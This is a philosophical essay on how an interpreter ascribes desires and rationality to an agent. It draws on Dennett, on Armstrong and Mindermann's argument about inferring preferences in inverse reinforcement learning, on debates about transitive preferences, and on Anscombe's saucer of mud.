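We could usually tell from his games whether he is a weak player trying to win or a skilled player trying to lose. A skilled player who wanted to lose would give away his queen early and expose his king, so he would lose even to beginners. A weak player who wants to win takes undefended pieces and protects his own when he notices a threat. But the man might also want to lose and be bad at it, so that he makes his good moves by mistake. This reading fits his games as well as the reading that he wants to win and plays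 badly.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its moves. The opponent could work through its program (the design stance) or calculate from its physical state (the physical stance), but the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for either. The opponent could still predict the computer's moves by assuming that it had the goal of winning and certain information about the board, working out the best move, and expecting the computer to make it. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and an intentional system is anything whose behaviour someone can explain and predict this way.

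Dennett thought it made no difference whether we call what we ascribe to the computer "beliefs" or something else, because the predictions are the same. His definition also doesn't require any particular inner design. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) describes Dennett's example of two robots that act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely resemble Mary's, while Sally's program produces the same actions in a quite different way. We can predict what all three will do from Mary's beliefs and desires, so there is no difference between them from the intentional stance.

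An interpreter also has to decide which goals to ascribe. The rules of chess supply the computer's goals. For creatures on a distant planet, Dennett suggested starting from their needs. If natural selection shaped them, an interpreter can work out what helps them survive and reproduce, and so which goals would suit them, without supposing that they share human tastes. In a later paper, which Stich quotes, Dennett made it a general rule that an interpreter should ascribe the desires a system "ought to have", given its biological needs and how it could realistically meet them. This is a principle of charity about desire, with biological needs in place of the interpreter's own values.

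Dennett thought that when a prediction fails, we first revise the information or goals we have ascribed, and only then doubt the system's rationality. So we might first suspect that the man at the club has misunderstood a rule, or that he comes for the company and hardly cares about the result. But Dennett also said that people who play a chess computer start with a high opinion of its rationality and lower it as flaws appear. His interpreter can therefore eventually conclude that the man plays badly.

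### Patterns that predict

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks whether ascriptions like these describe anything real. He considers a picture of 900 black or white dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots alternate between ten black and ten white, a much shorter description is possible, even if it has to list a few dots changed by random noise. Dennett proposes that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

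Dennett thought that goals are patterns of this kind in behaviour. His main example uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off and have eight neighbours. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next tick, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. A large enough arrangement of cells could work as a computer and play chess. Someone who knew only the rule for cells would have to calculate the states of trillions of them to predict what the arrangement would do. Someone who recognised a chess player could predict it by working out White's best move. This method would sometimes be wrong, but it saves so much work that Dennett was willing to accept many errors. He noted that even in ordinary chess, the intentional stance usually rules out only about ninety percent of the legal moves.

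By this standard, a goal can be real without being sensible. If "he is trying to lose" were the most efficient description of the man's moves, his wish to lose would be a real pattern, even though losing meets no need of his. This fits poorly with Dennett's rule that a system has the desires it ought to have. An interpreter would start by ascribing those desires to the man, but she could end up ascribing very different ones because they predict his moves better.

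Dennett also accepted that two patterns can be real at once. Jones may use a simple pattern that leaves a lot of noise, while Brown uses a complicated one that leaves less. If both make money by betting on the next dot, there may be no ground for saying that one of them is right. The chess player is a harder case, because "trying to win and playing badly" and "trying to lose and playing well" can predict the same moves. We might hope to choose the simpler description, since Dennett already measures patterns by how briefly we can describe the data.

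### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we cannot make this choice on grounds of simplicity. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer estimates what people want from what they do.

A policy, π, represents a person's behaviour by specifying what he would do in every situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, with higher numbers for what he wants more. A planner, p, which includes all the person's skills and biases, turns any reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π.

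Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the computer already knows the person's whole policy, so observing more behaviour cannot help. Even then, every reward function fits the person, because there is a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it is given.

Suppose the man at the club faces two positions. In the first, a bishop attacks his queen, and he leaves it there when he could save it. In the second, he takes an undefended rook when he could ignore it. Here are five readings of what he did, with the reward each gives to each move.

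| Reading | Save queen | Leave queen | Take rook | Ignore rook | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to win, misjudges the first position | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | Lower reward in the first position, higher in the second |
| Wants to lose, misjudges the second position | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Higher reward in the first position, lower in the second |
| Fully rational | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Higher reward in both |
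| Fully anti-rational | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Lower reward in both |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Leaves the queen and takes the rook whatever the rewards |

On the second reading, the man gave away his queen on purpose and then took the rook by mistake. We get this reading by reversing both the goal and the planner in the first. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so whenever a planner and a reward function fit someone's behavior, their reversals fit it too.

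Armstrong and Mindermann call readings like the last three degenerate. The fully rational man wants only to make the moves he makes. The anti-rational man hates each of his moves and always does what he hates most. The indifferent man wants nothing and follows a fixed list of responses.

With no limits on the planner, any goal can be made to fit the player's moves. Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Any program that produces a planner and a reward function can also produce the policy, by applying one to the other, so no reading that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But we can build each degenerate reading from the policy with a few extra lines of code. For the fully rational reading, we add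 "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else" and "choose the action with the highest reward". The degenerate readings are therefore always among the simplest. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes very little code, so the reading in which the player wants to lose is about as simple as the one in which the player wants to win.

The amount of code a reading needs depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that expressed the ordinary reading of the man in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their results to languages that can express these operations briefly, as common languages can. They also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no real difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three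 degenerate readings, but someone could construct new ones by applying one degenerate reading in some situations and another in the rest.

They also conjecture that the reading most people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and an accurate planner would have to include this difference. The reading would also have to reflect judgments about what is rational, which the policy alone does not supply, since they vary between cultures and even in one person from day to day. This makes the conjecture plausible, but the problem of reversal doesn't depend on it, because even if the correct reading were the simplest of all, its reversal would be almost as simple.

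A wrong choice could do a lot of harm. If the man wanted to lose, an assistant that saved his queen would be doing the worst thing possible in that position. Armstrong and Mindermann use regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one for a given reward function. They cite a proof that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret.

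### Normative assumptions and charity

People do often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result to Hume's claim that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is inexact, because what a man wants is a fact about him, whether or not he ought to want it. The result is more like the looseness in Karl's probabilities and desirabilities, except that here the goal itself can be reversed, while no reading of Karl reversed his preferences.

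Lewis's constraints do much to exclude the readings that these assumptions have to exclude. Rationalization excludes the anti-rational and indifferent readings, because the man's desires give him no reason for his moves on either reading. Charity about desires counts against the fully rational reading, because nothing in our values explains why someone would want, for its own sake, to leave a queen in one position and take a rook in another.

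The reversed reading is harder to rule out. In the two positions above, the man acts sensibly once and makes one mistake on each of the first two readings. But he also eats when he is hungry and turns up at the club on the right evening. If we reverse his goals and planning throughout his life, he becomes someone who wants to starve and miss his games, and who fails nearly every time. An interpreter who requires him to be roughly rational can reject that reading. If we reverse them only for chess, he is rational nearly everywhere, so she needs a further assumption. She might assume that people who take up a game usually want to win it, or that a person plans in much the same way at chess as elsewhere.

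Charity also lets an interpreter distinguish between two kinds of mistake that Armstrong and Mindermann's model treats alike. A man who thinks bishops move like rooks may have a good reason to leave his queen where a bishop can take it. Another man may know how bishops move but fail to notice the attack. In the model, both have faulty planners, but Lewis's interpreter can say that the first man acted reasonably on a false belief.

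Charity and normative assumptions might seem to be only conventions. Armstrong and Mindermann write as if each person has a real reward function that the assumptions help us find, so an assumption could be false of someone even though nothing in his behaviour would reveal it. An interpretationist thinks there is no such hidden fact, so she treats charity as part of what it means to want something. But another community might reverse the scheme for everyone, saying that people want what we say they are avoiding and nearly always fail to get it. Their predictions would be as good as ours. If they also reversed their words for pleasure and satisfaction, the difference would be a harmless convention, like writing debts as positive numbers.

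Reversing one man's goals while interpreting everyone else in the usual way would be a problem, because it would imply that he differs from other weak players when he behaves just as they do. Lewis's later view, on which we interpret people as members of a kind, gives us a reason not to do this.

### What more evidence could settle

Some uncertainty about rewards is much easier to deal with. The zero point and unit of a reward function don't matter, just as with utilities. Two reward functions may also make the same actions optimal in one environment but different actions optimal in another. If we know that an agent is perfectly rational, we can tell such reward functions apart by observing the agent in enough environments.

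Most methods assume instead that people are noisily rational, so that better actions are more likely but not certain. The usual version makes the probability of an action proportional to e^v, where v is the action's value to the person. Suppose the man chooses the stronger of two moves only one time in four. Then e^(v(strong) − v(weak)) = 1/3, so v(strong) − v(weak) = −ln 3, or about −1.1. The assumption makes his rewards identifiable, but a computer that used it would infer that he prefers the weaker move, when he actually plays it because he is bad at chess.

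Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that if an agent is noisily rational in this way, its behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines its rewards up to a constant. Skalse and Abate argued in 2024 that even slight errors in the assumed planner can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. Other researchers have built particular biases, such as short-sightedness, into the planner, or have had a computer start from noisy rationality and learn how people depart from it. These methods may work well in practice, but each still relies on an assumption about planning that behaviour alone cannot supply.

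Knowing how an agent works inside can help us tell what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a woman called Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, matching his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win, or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and judges from his manner that he will. One program for Alice calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above 0.5. Another calculates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Both make the call here, but anyone who read the program could apparently tell what she wanted.

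This works only if the number labelled as her chance of winning in the second program really is her chance of winning. If it is her chance of losing, she calls when she expects to win, so she wants the money after all. The interpreter could check whether the number falls when Bob looks confident. If it does, and Alice takes confidence as a sign of a strong hand, the number is her chance of winning. But if she takes confidence as a sign of bluffing, the number is her chance of losing. From the program, we can learn that Alice is watching Bob and not her cards, which we can't learn from her call. But to work out what she wants, we still need an assumption about how she interprets what she sees.

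### Leaving room for irrationality

If charity made interpreters treat everyone as rational, they could never say that the man at the club simply plays badly. Stich made this objection to Dennett in his essay, first published in 1981. An ideally rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so it can never get a sum wrong. But when a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents.

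Stich thought ideal rationality was just as unsuitable for ascribing desires. He described a man who dislikes the heat but spends his vacation in the desert to find a spider for his collection. The spider is worth nothing, and the man doesn't think it is pretty. It would be strange to say he ought to want it, but he clearly does. Stich doubted that there was any general theory of what creatures ought to want. He asked whether he should want to father as many children as possible, and whether a frog should.

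Dennett sometimes replied that when people fall short of rationality, they can't be coherently described in terms of beliefs. At other times he allowed interpreters to add what they have learned about human failings to a basic framework of rationality. He was reluctant to set a limit on how much error is allowed, and compared such a limit to a rule that a game still counts as chess if it has no more than a certain number of illegal moves.

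Stich, like Grandy, preferred to measure other people against ourselves. This standard explains why only some errors puzzle us. We easily understand how an engineer could miss a danger if seeing it requires a theorem nobody has proved yet. But if a worker had memorised the instruction to evacuate the building when a red light flashes, saw it flash, and said that evacuating never occurred to him, we would look for a hidden motive. Leaving a queen undefended is a familiar kind of mistake, so on Stich's view the interpreter can accept it as one.

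Lewis could accept it too. He thought that common sense credits people with "imperfect, near-enough rationality", and that they need only this much to have beliefs and desires. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels (2022), in *Delusions and Madmen*, reject any such requirement, but they agree that evidence of actual human irrationality does not refute Lewis's version. In a well-known experiment, most people judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, but people reason well enough in many other situations. Patients with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often still draw inferences from this belief or act on it. Lewis did not say precisely how much rationality is enough, but roughly, people need enough for common sense to predict and explain what they do.

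Smithies and colleagues argue instead from imaginary cases. They describe a patient who feels certain that an impostor has replaced his wife. The feeling has no sensible connection with his evidence, reasoning, speech or actions, but they think he still believes it, because being disposed to feel convinced of something is enough for believing it. They then imagine a whole species whose beliefs are all like this. Schwarz, in *On Smithies, Lennon, and Samuels on irrational belief*, replies that such a patient ought to find the feeling strange, since it clashes with everything else he thinks, and should not conclude that he believes what it suggests. Schwarz also doubts that an isolated feeling could be about a wife or an abduction. This second objection seems stronger, because Smithies and colleagues leave open how the feeling gets its content, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that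 experiences have content by nature.

The man at the club is much less extreme. However bad his mistakes at chess, an interpreter can still take him to want to win, provided he acts sensibly often enough elsewhere for her to see how his desires lead to action. If he failed in the same way at everything he seemed to attempt, she would have no successes to go by and little reason to say that he wanted to win rather than lose.

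## A traveller whose choices go in a circle

Choosing a holiday takes no skill, so an interpreter cannot excuse an odd choice as she would a careless move at chess. The philosopher John Broome imagined a traveller, Maurice, who chooses Rome over mountaineering, and staying at home over Rome. If his preferences were transitive, he would also choose home over mountaineering, but when those are his options, he goes mountaineering.

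Filipović (2024) sets out Maurice's reasons in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Cities bore him, so he would rather stay at home than visit Rome. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because that choice seems to him cultured.

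These reasons suggest that "staying at home" covers two outcomes. Let H₁ be staying at home when the alternative was Rome, and H₂ staying at home after refusing the mountains. With R for Rome, M for mountaineering and ">" for "is better in Maurice's eyes than", his preferences are

H₁ > R > M > H₂

This is an ordinary ranking from best to worst, and the circle has gone.

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells a similar example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit and her host keeps the other. She takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but between the two apples she politely takes the small one. Taking the big apple is greedy only if it leaves her host with the small one, so she too is ranking four outcomes, not three.

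Maurice's case does not show that "better than" really can go in a circle, even though the value of staying at home depends on what else he could have done. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that this kind of dependence is necessary for a circle but not sufficient, and Maurice's four outcomes form a line despite it.

### How transitivity becomes empty

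But the same method works for people with much worse reasons. Filipović describes an investor called Herb who wants only a high return on his money. He hates the idea of buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen, and of buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, but he likes the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault. So he chooses Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen and Volkswagen over Fiat. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are as transitive as Maurice's.

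Three options make three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of choice between them, two of which are circles. If there are only three outcomes, transitivity rules out the two circles. But if each option counts as a different outcome depending on the alternative, there are six outcomes, and each appears in only one choice. Transitivity only constrains preferences that have an outcome in common, so it rules out none of the eight patterns. The six outcomes can be ranked without ties in 720 ways, and each pattern, including the circles, fits exactly 90 of them.

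Broome used this result against a view about rationality that goes back to Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he calls someone an extreme Humean if she thinks no preferences are ever irrational. A moderate Humean agrees that no preference is irrational on its own but thinks some combinations are, the standard example being preferences that go in a circle. Broome argued that if people may divide outcomes however they like, transitivity permits every pattern of choice, so the moderate Humean becomes an extreme one.

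### Broome's requirement of indifference

Broome's remedy was to limit the differences that can justify a preference. Filipović quotes two versions of it from Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). The principle of individuation counts two outcomes as different exactly when some difference between them could justify a preference. Under the requirement of indifference, we can divide outcomes as finely as we like, but people must be indifferent between two outcomes with no such difference between them. Broome thought the two versions were roughly equivalent.

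Suppose that refusing the mountains is not cowardly, and that H₁ and H₂ differ only in what the alternative was. Under the requirement, Maurice must then be indifferent between them. But he prefers H₁ to R, R to M and M to H₂, so by transitivity he prefers H₁ to H₂. His circular preferences are therefore irrational, because they break the requirement. If refusing the mountains is cowardly, however, H₂ is worse than H₁ in a way that justifies his preference, and he is rational.

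Mamou takes the principle of individuation to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same outcome. Filipović thinks that for Broome, whether they are the same depends on whether staying at home really would be cowardly. Filipović's reading seems better, since Mamou also reports that Broome did not commit himself on whether Maurice is rational.

A moderate Humean cannot accept either version, because both imply that certain preferences are irrational whatever else the person prefers, and she denies this.

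### Hurley on what a preference can be about

Broome asked which preferences are rational. In *Natural Reasons* (1989), Susan Hurley asked what makes it the case that someone has one preference and not another, which is closer to Lewis's question about Karl. She too concluded that there must be limits on the content of preferences, and that consistency cannot supply them.

Beesley (2011), in *Making sense of reasons*, explains the argument through what economists call extended preferences, which are preferences among whole lives, including the character and tastes of the person who lives them. Someone might prefer being a contented carpenter who loves wood to being a rich lawyer who hates the law. If we include every difference between people in the options, perhaps everyone would rank them alike, because nothing would be left to make people disagree. An interpreter could then check anyone's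 actual preferences against this shared ranking.

Hurley objected that nothing would be left to determine what the ranking was about, either. Suppose that everyone ranks life A above life B. They may care about happiness, or they may care about what Beesley calls "schmappiness", which is happiness on every day of a life except the 2011th. Countless other distinctions would fit the same ranking. Ordinary people's needs and concerns make some of these distinctions more plausible than others, but the argument has moved everything of that kind out of the people and into the options.

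Hurley's solution was that values limit which distinctions an interpreter may use. A wish for a long life unless one is in pain is easier to ascribe than one with an exception for people born on a Monday, because there is value in avoiding pain but none in the Monday exception. She thought that what is valuable for a creature depends on its nature, which includes the choices that creatures of its kind tend to make, so values and preferences depend on each other.

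### An argument against content neutrality

Content neutrality is the view that an agent could have any preferences at all, provided that they fit together. Broome's and Hurley's arguments can be combined into an argument against it:

1. An agent has preferences only if they are largely transitive.
2. If an interpreter may divide outcomes as finely as she likes, every pattern of choice is transitive.
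3. So there must be a limit on which differences she may treat as mattering to the agent.
4. Only facts about what is worth caring about can provide this limit.
5. So which preferences an agent can have depends partly on what is worth caring about.

### Transitivity and the measurement of length

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which someone with circular preferences pays for one swap after another and ends up with what he had at the start. At best this shows that circular preferences are unwise. Step 1 is the stronger claim that someone whose preferences were mostly circular would not have preferences at all.

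Davidson held this stronger view. He compared preference with length to show that transitivity is part of what we mean by preference, just as it is part of what we mean by "longer than". He doubted that anything could clearly convince us that a man, at one time and without changing his mind, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. We would be more inclined to think that we had misunderstood one of his choices. This view allows for an occasional circle, just as one bad measurement doesn't stop us from measuring rods. But if most of a person's choices went in circles, we would have little reason to call them expressions of preference.

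The comparison also helps explain why an interpreter cannot divide outcomes without limit. Someone whose measurements of three rods form a circle can always say that one rod shrank between comparisons. She has a good reason to say so if the room had grown cooler and that rod is made of a metal that contracts in the cold. But if she says it whenever her results conflict, no result could ever count as evidence that she made a mistake, and we learn nothing about the rods from her numbers. Similarly, an interpreter who splits an outcome in two whenever someone's choices form a circle will always find a transitive ranking, but she learns nothing about the person by finding it.

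A theory of what makes metal expand and contract limits the excuses about rods, and that theory doesn't include any view about which lengths are good. This is a reason to be suspicious of step 4, because the limit on dividing outcomes might also come from a theory of what affects people's choices.

### Preferences that nobody can act on

Step 2 is true of choices, but people may have preferences they could never act on. In 1996 James Dreier used this point to defend the moderate Humean. Maurice can never choose between H₁ and mountaineering, because H₁ is staying at home when the alternative is Rome. But he can still ask himself which he would like more, and if his preferences are transitive the answer must be H₁. If he says he would rather go mountaineering, or that he had never noticed the circle and doesn't care what the alternative is, his preferences are irrational, so transitivity still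 rules something out.

Mamou objects that this test can give the wrong result. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. But she feels homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home, so she chooses home over Rome. Her choices make sense even if she does not prefer H₁ to mountaineering. One reply is that Mauricette distinguishes two ways of visiting Rome rather than two ways of staying at home, so the test should be whether she prefers Rome without the homesickness to staying at home. Mamou thinks it is too much to expect people to check all such comparisons before calling themselves rational. Even if he is right, an interpreter needs to know only what Mauricette would prefer, whether or not she has ever thought about it.

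A more serious difficulty is that these preferences may not exist. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, adopts a definition common in economics, on which preferring A to B means that one would choose A if one had a choice between them. On this definition, it is hard to see how Maurice could have a preference between H₁ and mountaineering, since the choice is impossible. But Davidson's interpreter, following Jeffrey, starts from which sentences a person would prefer to be true. Maurice can prefer "I stay at home, and Rome was the alternative" to be true rather than "I go mountaineering", even though nobody could offer him that choice.

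Mamou shows how Maurice looks in Jeffrey's theory. To put numbers on it, suppose that the desirability of staying at home without cowardice is 3, of Rome 2, of mountaineering 1, and of staying at home as a coward 0. If p is the probability that staying at home would be cowardly, then

des(home) = 3(1 − p) + 0p = 3(1 − p)

When the alternative is Rome, p is 0, so home gets 3 and beats Rome. When the alternative is mountaineering, p is 1, so home gets 0 and loses. If Maurice doesn't yet know what the alternative will be and p is 0.5, home gets 1.5, which puts it between Rome and mountaineering. His ranking is transitive for any single value of p, and his choices form a circle only because each offer changes the probability.

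Herb could use the same calculation, with "Volkswagen is the alternative" in place of cowardice. He could also pass Dreier's test, since he may well prefer Fiat, when Renault is the alternative, to Volkswagen. Filipović objects that Dreier's view therefore fails to explain why such preferences are rational, and that it allows any circle of preferences as long as the person has the right further preferences. The objection is strong if the aim is to say who is rational, but it matters less if the aim is to say what Herb wants, because an interpretationist can agree that he has foolish preferences. For the interpretationist, Dreier's point shows that transitivity restricts whole sets of preferences, even if it never rules out a pattern of choices by itself.

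### What the agent already cares about

Mamou also questions step 3, but on different grounds. He argues that decision theory applies only after someone has described the outcomes, and that the description must already include everything the agent cares about. Maurice has four outcomes and is consistent if cowardice matters to him, but has three and is inconsistent if it doesn't. Maurice cannot use both descriptions at once, and decision theory isn't meant to settle which one is right. So a moderate Humean can say that, once the outcomes are correctly described, the only requirement on preferences is consistency.

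This may save the moderate Humean, but it doesn't help the radical interpreter. She has to find out what Maurice cares about, so she needs some way to choose between the descriptions.

Another of Mamou's examples shows why an interpreter needs some limit on how finely she distinguishes outcomes. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the same programmes are described as one in which 400 people will die and one with a one-third chance that nobody will, most people prefer the gamble. Psychologists usually call this a mistake caused by the wording. Without a limit, the interpreter could always avoid calling it a mistake by supposing that people care about the difference between being saved and not dying, and nobody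 would count as making a mistake of this kind.

### Limits from psychology

Humeans can accept that there must be a limit but deny that it depends on what is worth caring about. Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that people are moved by the properties of their options rather than by the options themselves. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to see a film tonight but doesn't want to disappoint his mother, who hoped to spend the evening with him. Going out has one property that attracts him and another that puts him off. Dietrich and List (2009) developed a similar formal theory, in which an agent's preferences depend on the reasons that motivate him and on how he weighs combinations of them. On either view, outcomes are different for Maurice if they differ in a property that moves him, whether or not it should.

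An interpreter can look for such a property in the rest of a person's life. If Maurice hates to be a coward, this should show when he has to complain to a rude waiter or own up to a mistake at work. If the alternative matters to Herb only when he is choosing between these three shares, saying that he cares about it just repeats what he chose, like saying that the chess player wants only to make the moves he makes. But if Herb avoids Italian things whenever the alternative is German, whether he is buying shares, wine or shoes, and is upset when he can't, the interpreter has found a real concern, even if it is a silly one.

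Filipović thinks this kind of limit is still too permissive, because people with circular choices can usually name some feature that mattered to them. But naming a feature is not enough if the interpreter can check whether it affects their other choices.

Hurley's deeper objection was that some of the distinctions people care about are themselves evaluative. Her examples include bravery and cowardice. If nobody could pick out cowardly acts without understanding what is bad about them, the interpreter would need to understand values just to say what Maurice wants to avoid.

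Beesley wants an account of interpretation that doesn't depend on values, and he considers several replies. One is that an interpreter should prefer simpler distinctions, so that a preference for apples over oranges is easier to ascribe than one that holds only when bananas are nearby. He doubts that any available measure of simplicity gives the right results. Another reply is that "cowardly" has a descriptive part, perhaps something like backing out of danger through fear, and that it is a basic fact about interpretable creatures that they draw distinctions like this one. Beesley argues only that this is possible. It doesn't explain why some distinctions have this status and others don't, though he points out that Hurley also needs to explain how we recognise values.

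A further reply does not require separating the two parts of "cowardly". An anthropologist may need to understand a community's idea of impurity from the inside before she can predict which foods its members will refuse. She needn't agree that the foods are impure, or that impurity matters. Similarly, an interpreter may need to know what Maurice finds bad about cowardice, but she needn't think it bad herself. So Hurley's examples show that interpreters have to understand values, but not that the values have to be correct.

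Limits based on real value also have problems. In a criticism Filipović adapts from José Luis Bermúdez, Maurice expects to spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing this after turning down the real ones. It is unclear whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse in a way that justifies a preference. If it does, Herb's hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen may justify one too. If it doesn't, Maurice can ask why he should follow a standard that ignores something he minds.

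Filipović concludes that we should stop dividing outcomes more finely and accept that transitivity is required only in some areas of life. That is hard to reconcile with Davidson's view unless those areas cover most of what a person does. The psychological limit has a smaller drawback, which is that Herb may have a real but ridiculous preference.

### Consistent desires for worthless things

Accepting that there must be limits on how we divide outcomes does not by itself exclude strange ends. Suppose a man wants, for its own sake, to touch as many lampposts as he can. He prefers a walk with 40 lampposts to one with 30, one with 30 to one with 20, and one with 40 to one with 20. He ignores what the alternatives were, and his preferences stay the same from week to week.

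We can make this man consistent without dividing outcomes in a suspicious way, and transitivity still rules out many patterns of choice for him. If he chose 40 lampposts over 30, 30 over 20 and then 20 over 40, he couldn't explain the circle by pointing to some other difference between the walks, because the number of lampposts is all he cares about. That number therefore keeps transitivity from becoming empty just as well as something valuable would.

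Broome's requirement of indifference would still count against him. If touching one more lamppost is no reason to prefer a walk, he ought to be indifferent between 30 and 40. But the problem of emptiness shows only that there must be some requirement of this kind, and a much weaker one would solve it, such as a rule against preferences that depend on nothing but the alternative. Broome's requirement is also one of rationality, so a man who breaks it still has the preference, even though it is irrational.

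Hurley's argument is more threatening, since it is about which preferences an interpreter can ascribe. The man's walks fit the hypothesis that he wants to touch lampposts, but they also fit the hypothesis that he wants to touch them every day except some future day. Something has to favour the first hypothesis, but whatever does, whether simplicity or the way his mind works, need not imply that lampposts are worth touching. An interpreter who refuses to ascribe the desire needs a different objection, for example that she cannot see what anyone would find attractive about touching a lamppost.

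## Craving a saucer of mud, and turning on every radio

The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe pressed this objection in *Intention* (1957), a short book about what it is to act on purpose. She asked readers to imagine telling someone, "I want a saucer of mud". The other person will probably ask what the mud is for. If the speaker answers that it isn't for anything and he just wants it, the other person will try to find out what he sees in it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol, or it delights him, or he likes to own things. If the speaker rejects all these suggestions and says only that he happens to want it, Anscombe thought he was talking nonsense.

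She called the missing answer a desirability characterisation, a description that shows what is good about the thing and ends the questions. If a man says he wants to lie in the mud because it is cool and pleasant, nobody needs to ask why he wants something pleasant. Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, traces the idea to the medieval maxim that we desire whatever we desire *sub specie boni*. Philosophers now call this the guise of the good, the thesis that to desire something is to regard it as good in some way.

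*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes both parts of Anscombe's own requirement. The man must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and the good he sees in it "must really be one of the many forms of good". He may be wrong that the thing has that good. Someone can want mud as a cure for rheumatism even if it cures nothing, because health is a form of good. The first part alone would exclude very little, since a man might regard touching lampposts as good in itself, so the limit on what people can want comes mainly from the second.

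### Two ways of failing to understand

Lenman thinks Anscombe conflated two kinds of unintelligibility. We may be unable to tell what a person wants, or we may know what he wants but be unable to see why anyone would want it.

A request for mud has the first problem because "I want a saucer of mud" leaves out a verb. "I want a fish" means that I want to eat one if I am in a restaurant, and to catch one if I am on a riverbank with a rod. Listeners fill in the missing verb from their knowledge of what people usually do with fish. They have no such knowledge about saucers of mud, so they cannot tell whether the man wants to eat the mud, own it or look at it. He can easily fix this by saying that he wants someone to bring him a saucer of mud and place it in his hands. We then know what he wants, and Lenman points out that this is precisely why we think him weird. That leaves only the second problem,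 which also arises with a passenger who asks for the most uncomfortable seat on the plane.

Lenman is right that the man's sentence makes sense, but a sentence can make sense and still be true of no one, as "He is taller than himself" is. To know whether a man could want mud placed in his hands, and want it for no further purpose, an interpretationist has to know what would make the ascription of that desire true.

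Lenman also offers an explanation of why Anscombe's demand seems reasonable. People mostly want things for features that other people want too, so we expect to find such a feature. Desirability characteristics, he says, may be "the children rather than the parents" of our stable habits of desiring and liking. Anscombe had considered this explanation and denied that the issue was merely what is usual. Some examples support her. Very few people collect airline sick bags, but we can still understand it because we know what it is like to enjoy completing a set. Lenman could answer that collecting is a usual kind of aim with an unusual object, but that answer will not work for wanting a saucer of mud until somebody says what kind of aim it is.

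### Lewis's presumption against mud

Lewis used Anscombe's example for a different purpose. In his 1986 book, he wrote that principles of humanity create a presumption in favour of some contents and against others. He applied this to basic desires in *Reduction of Mind* (1994), where he cited Anscombe's pages. He granted that there is no disputing about tastes, but added that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible", using "bedrock" to mean basic.

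Lewis's limit is a rule of common-sense psychology for assigning contents to inner states, and it does not require the man to have any view about whether mud is good. It is only a presumption, so evidence can defeat it. It limits which desires people can lack as well as which they can have. Lenman mentions a man of 25 who has no interest in sex, and agrees that we might look for a special explanation. But there are plenty of such people, and no one needs to find the explanation before believing them. So at least some presumptions of this kind are fairly easy to defeat.

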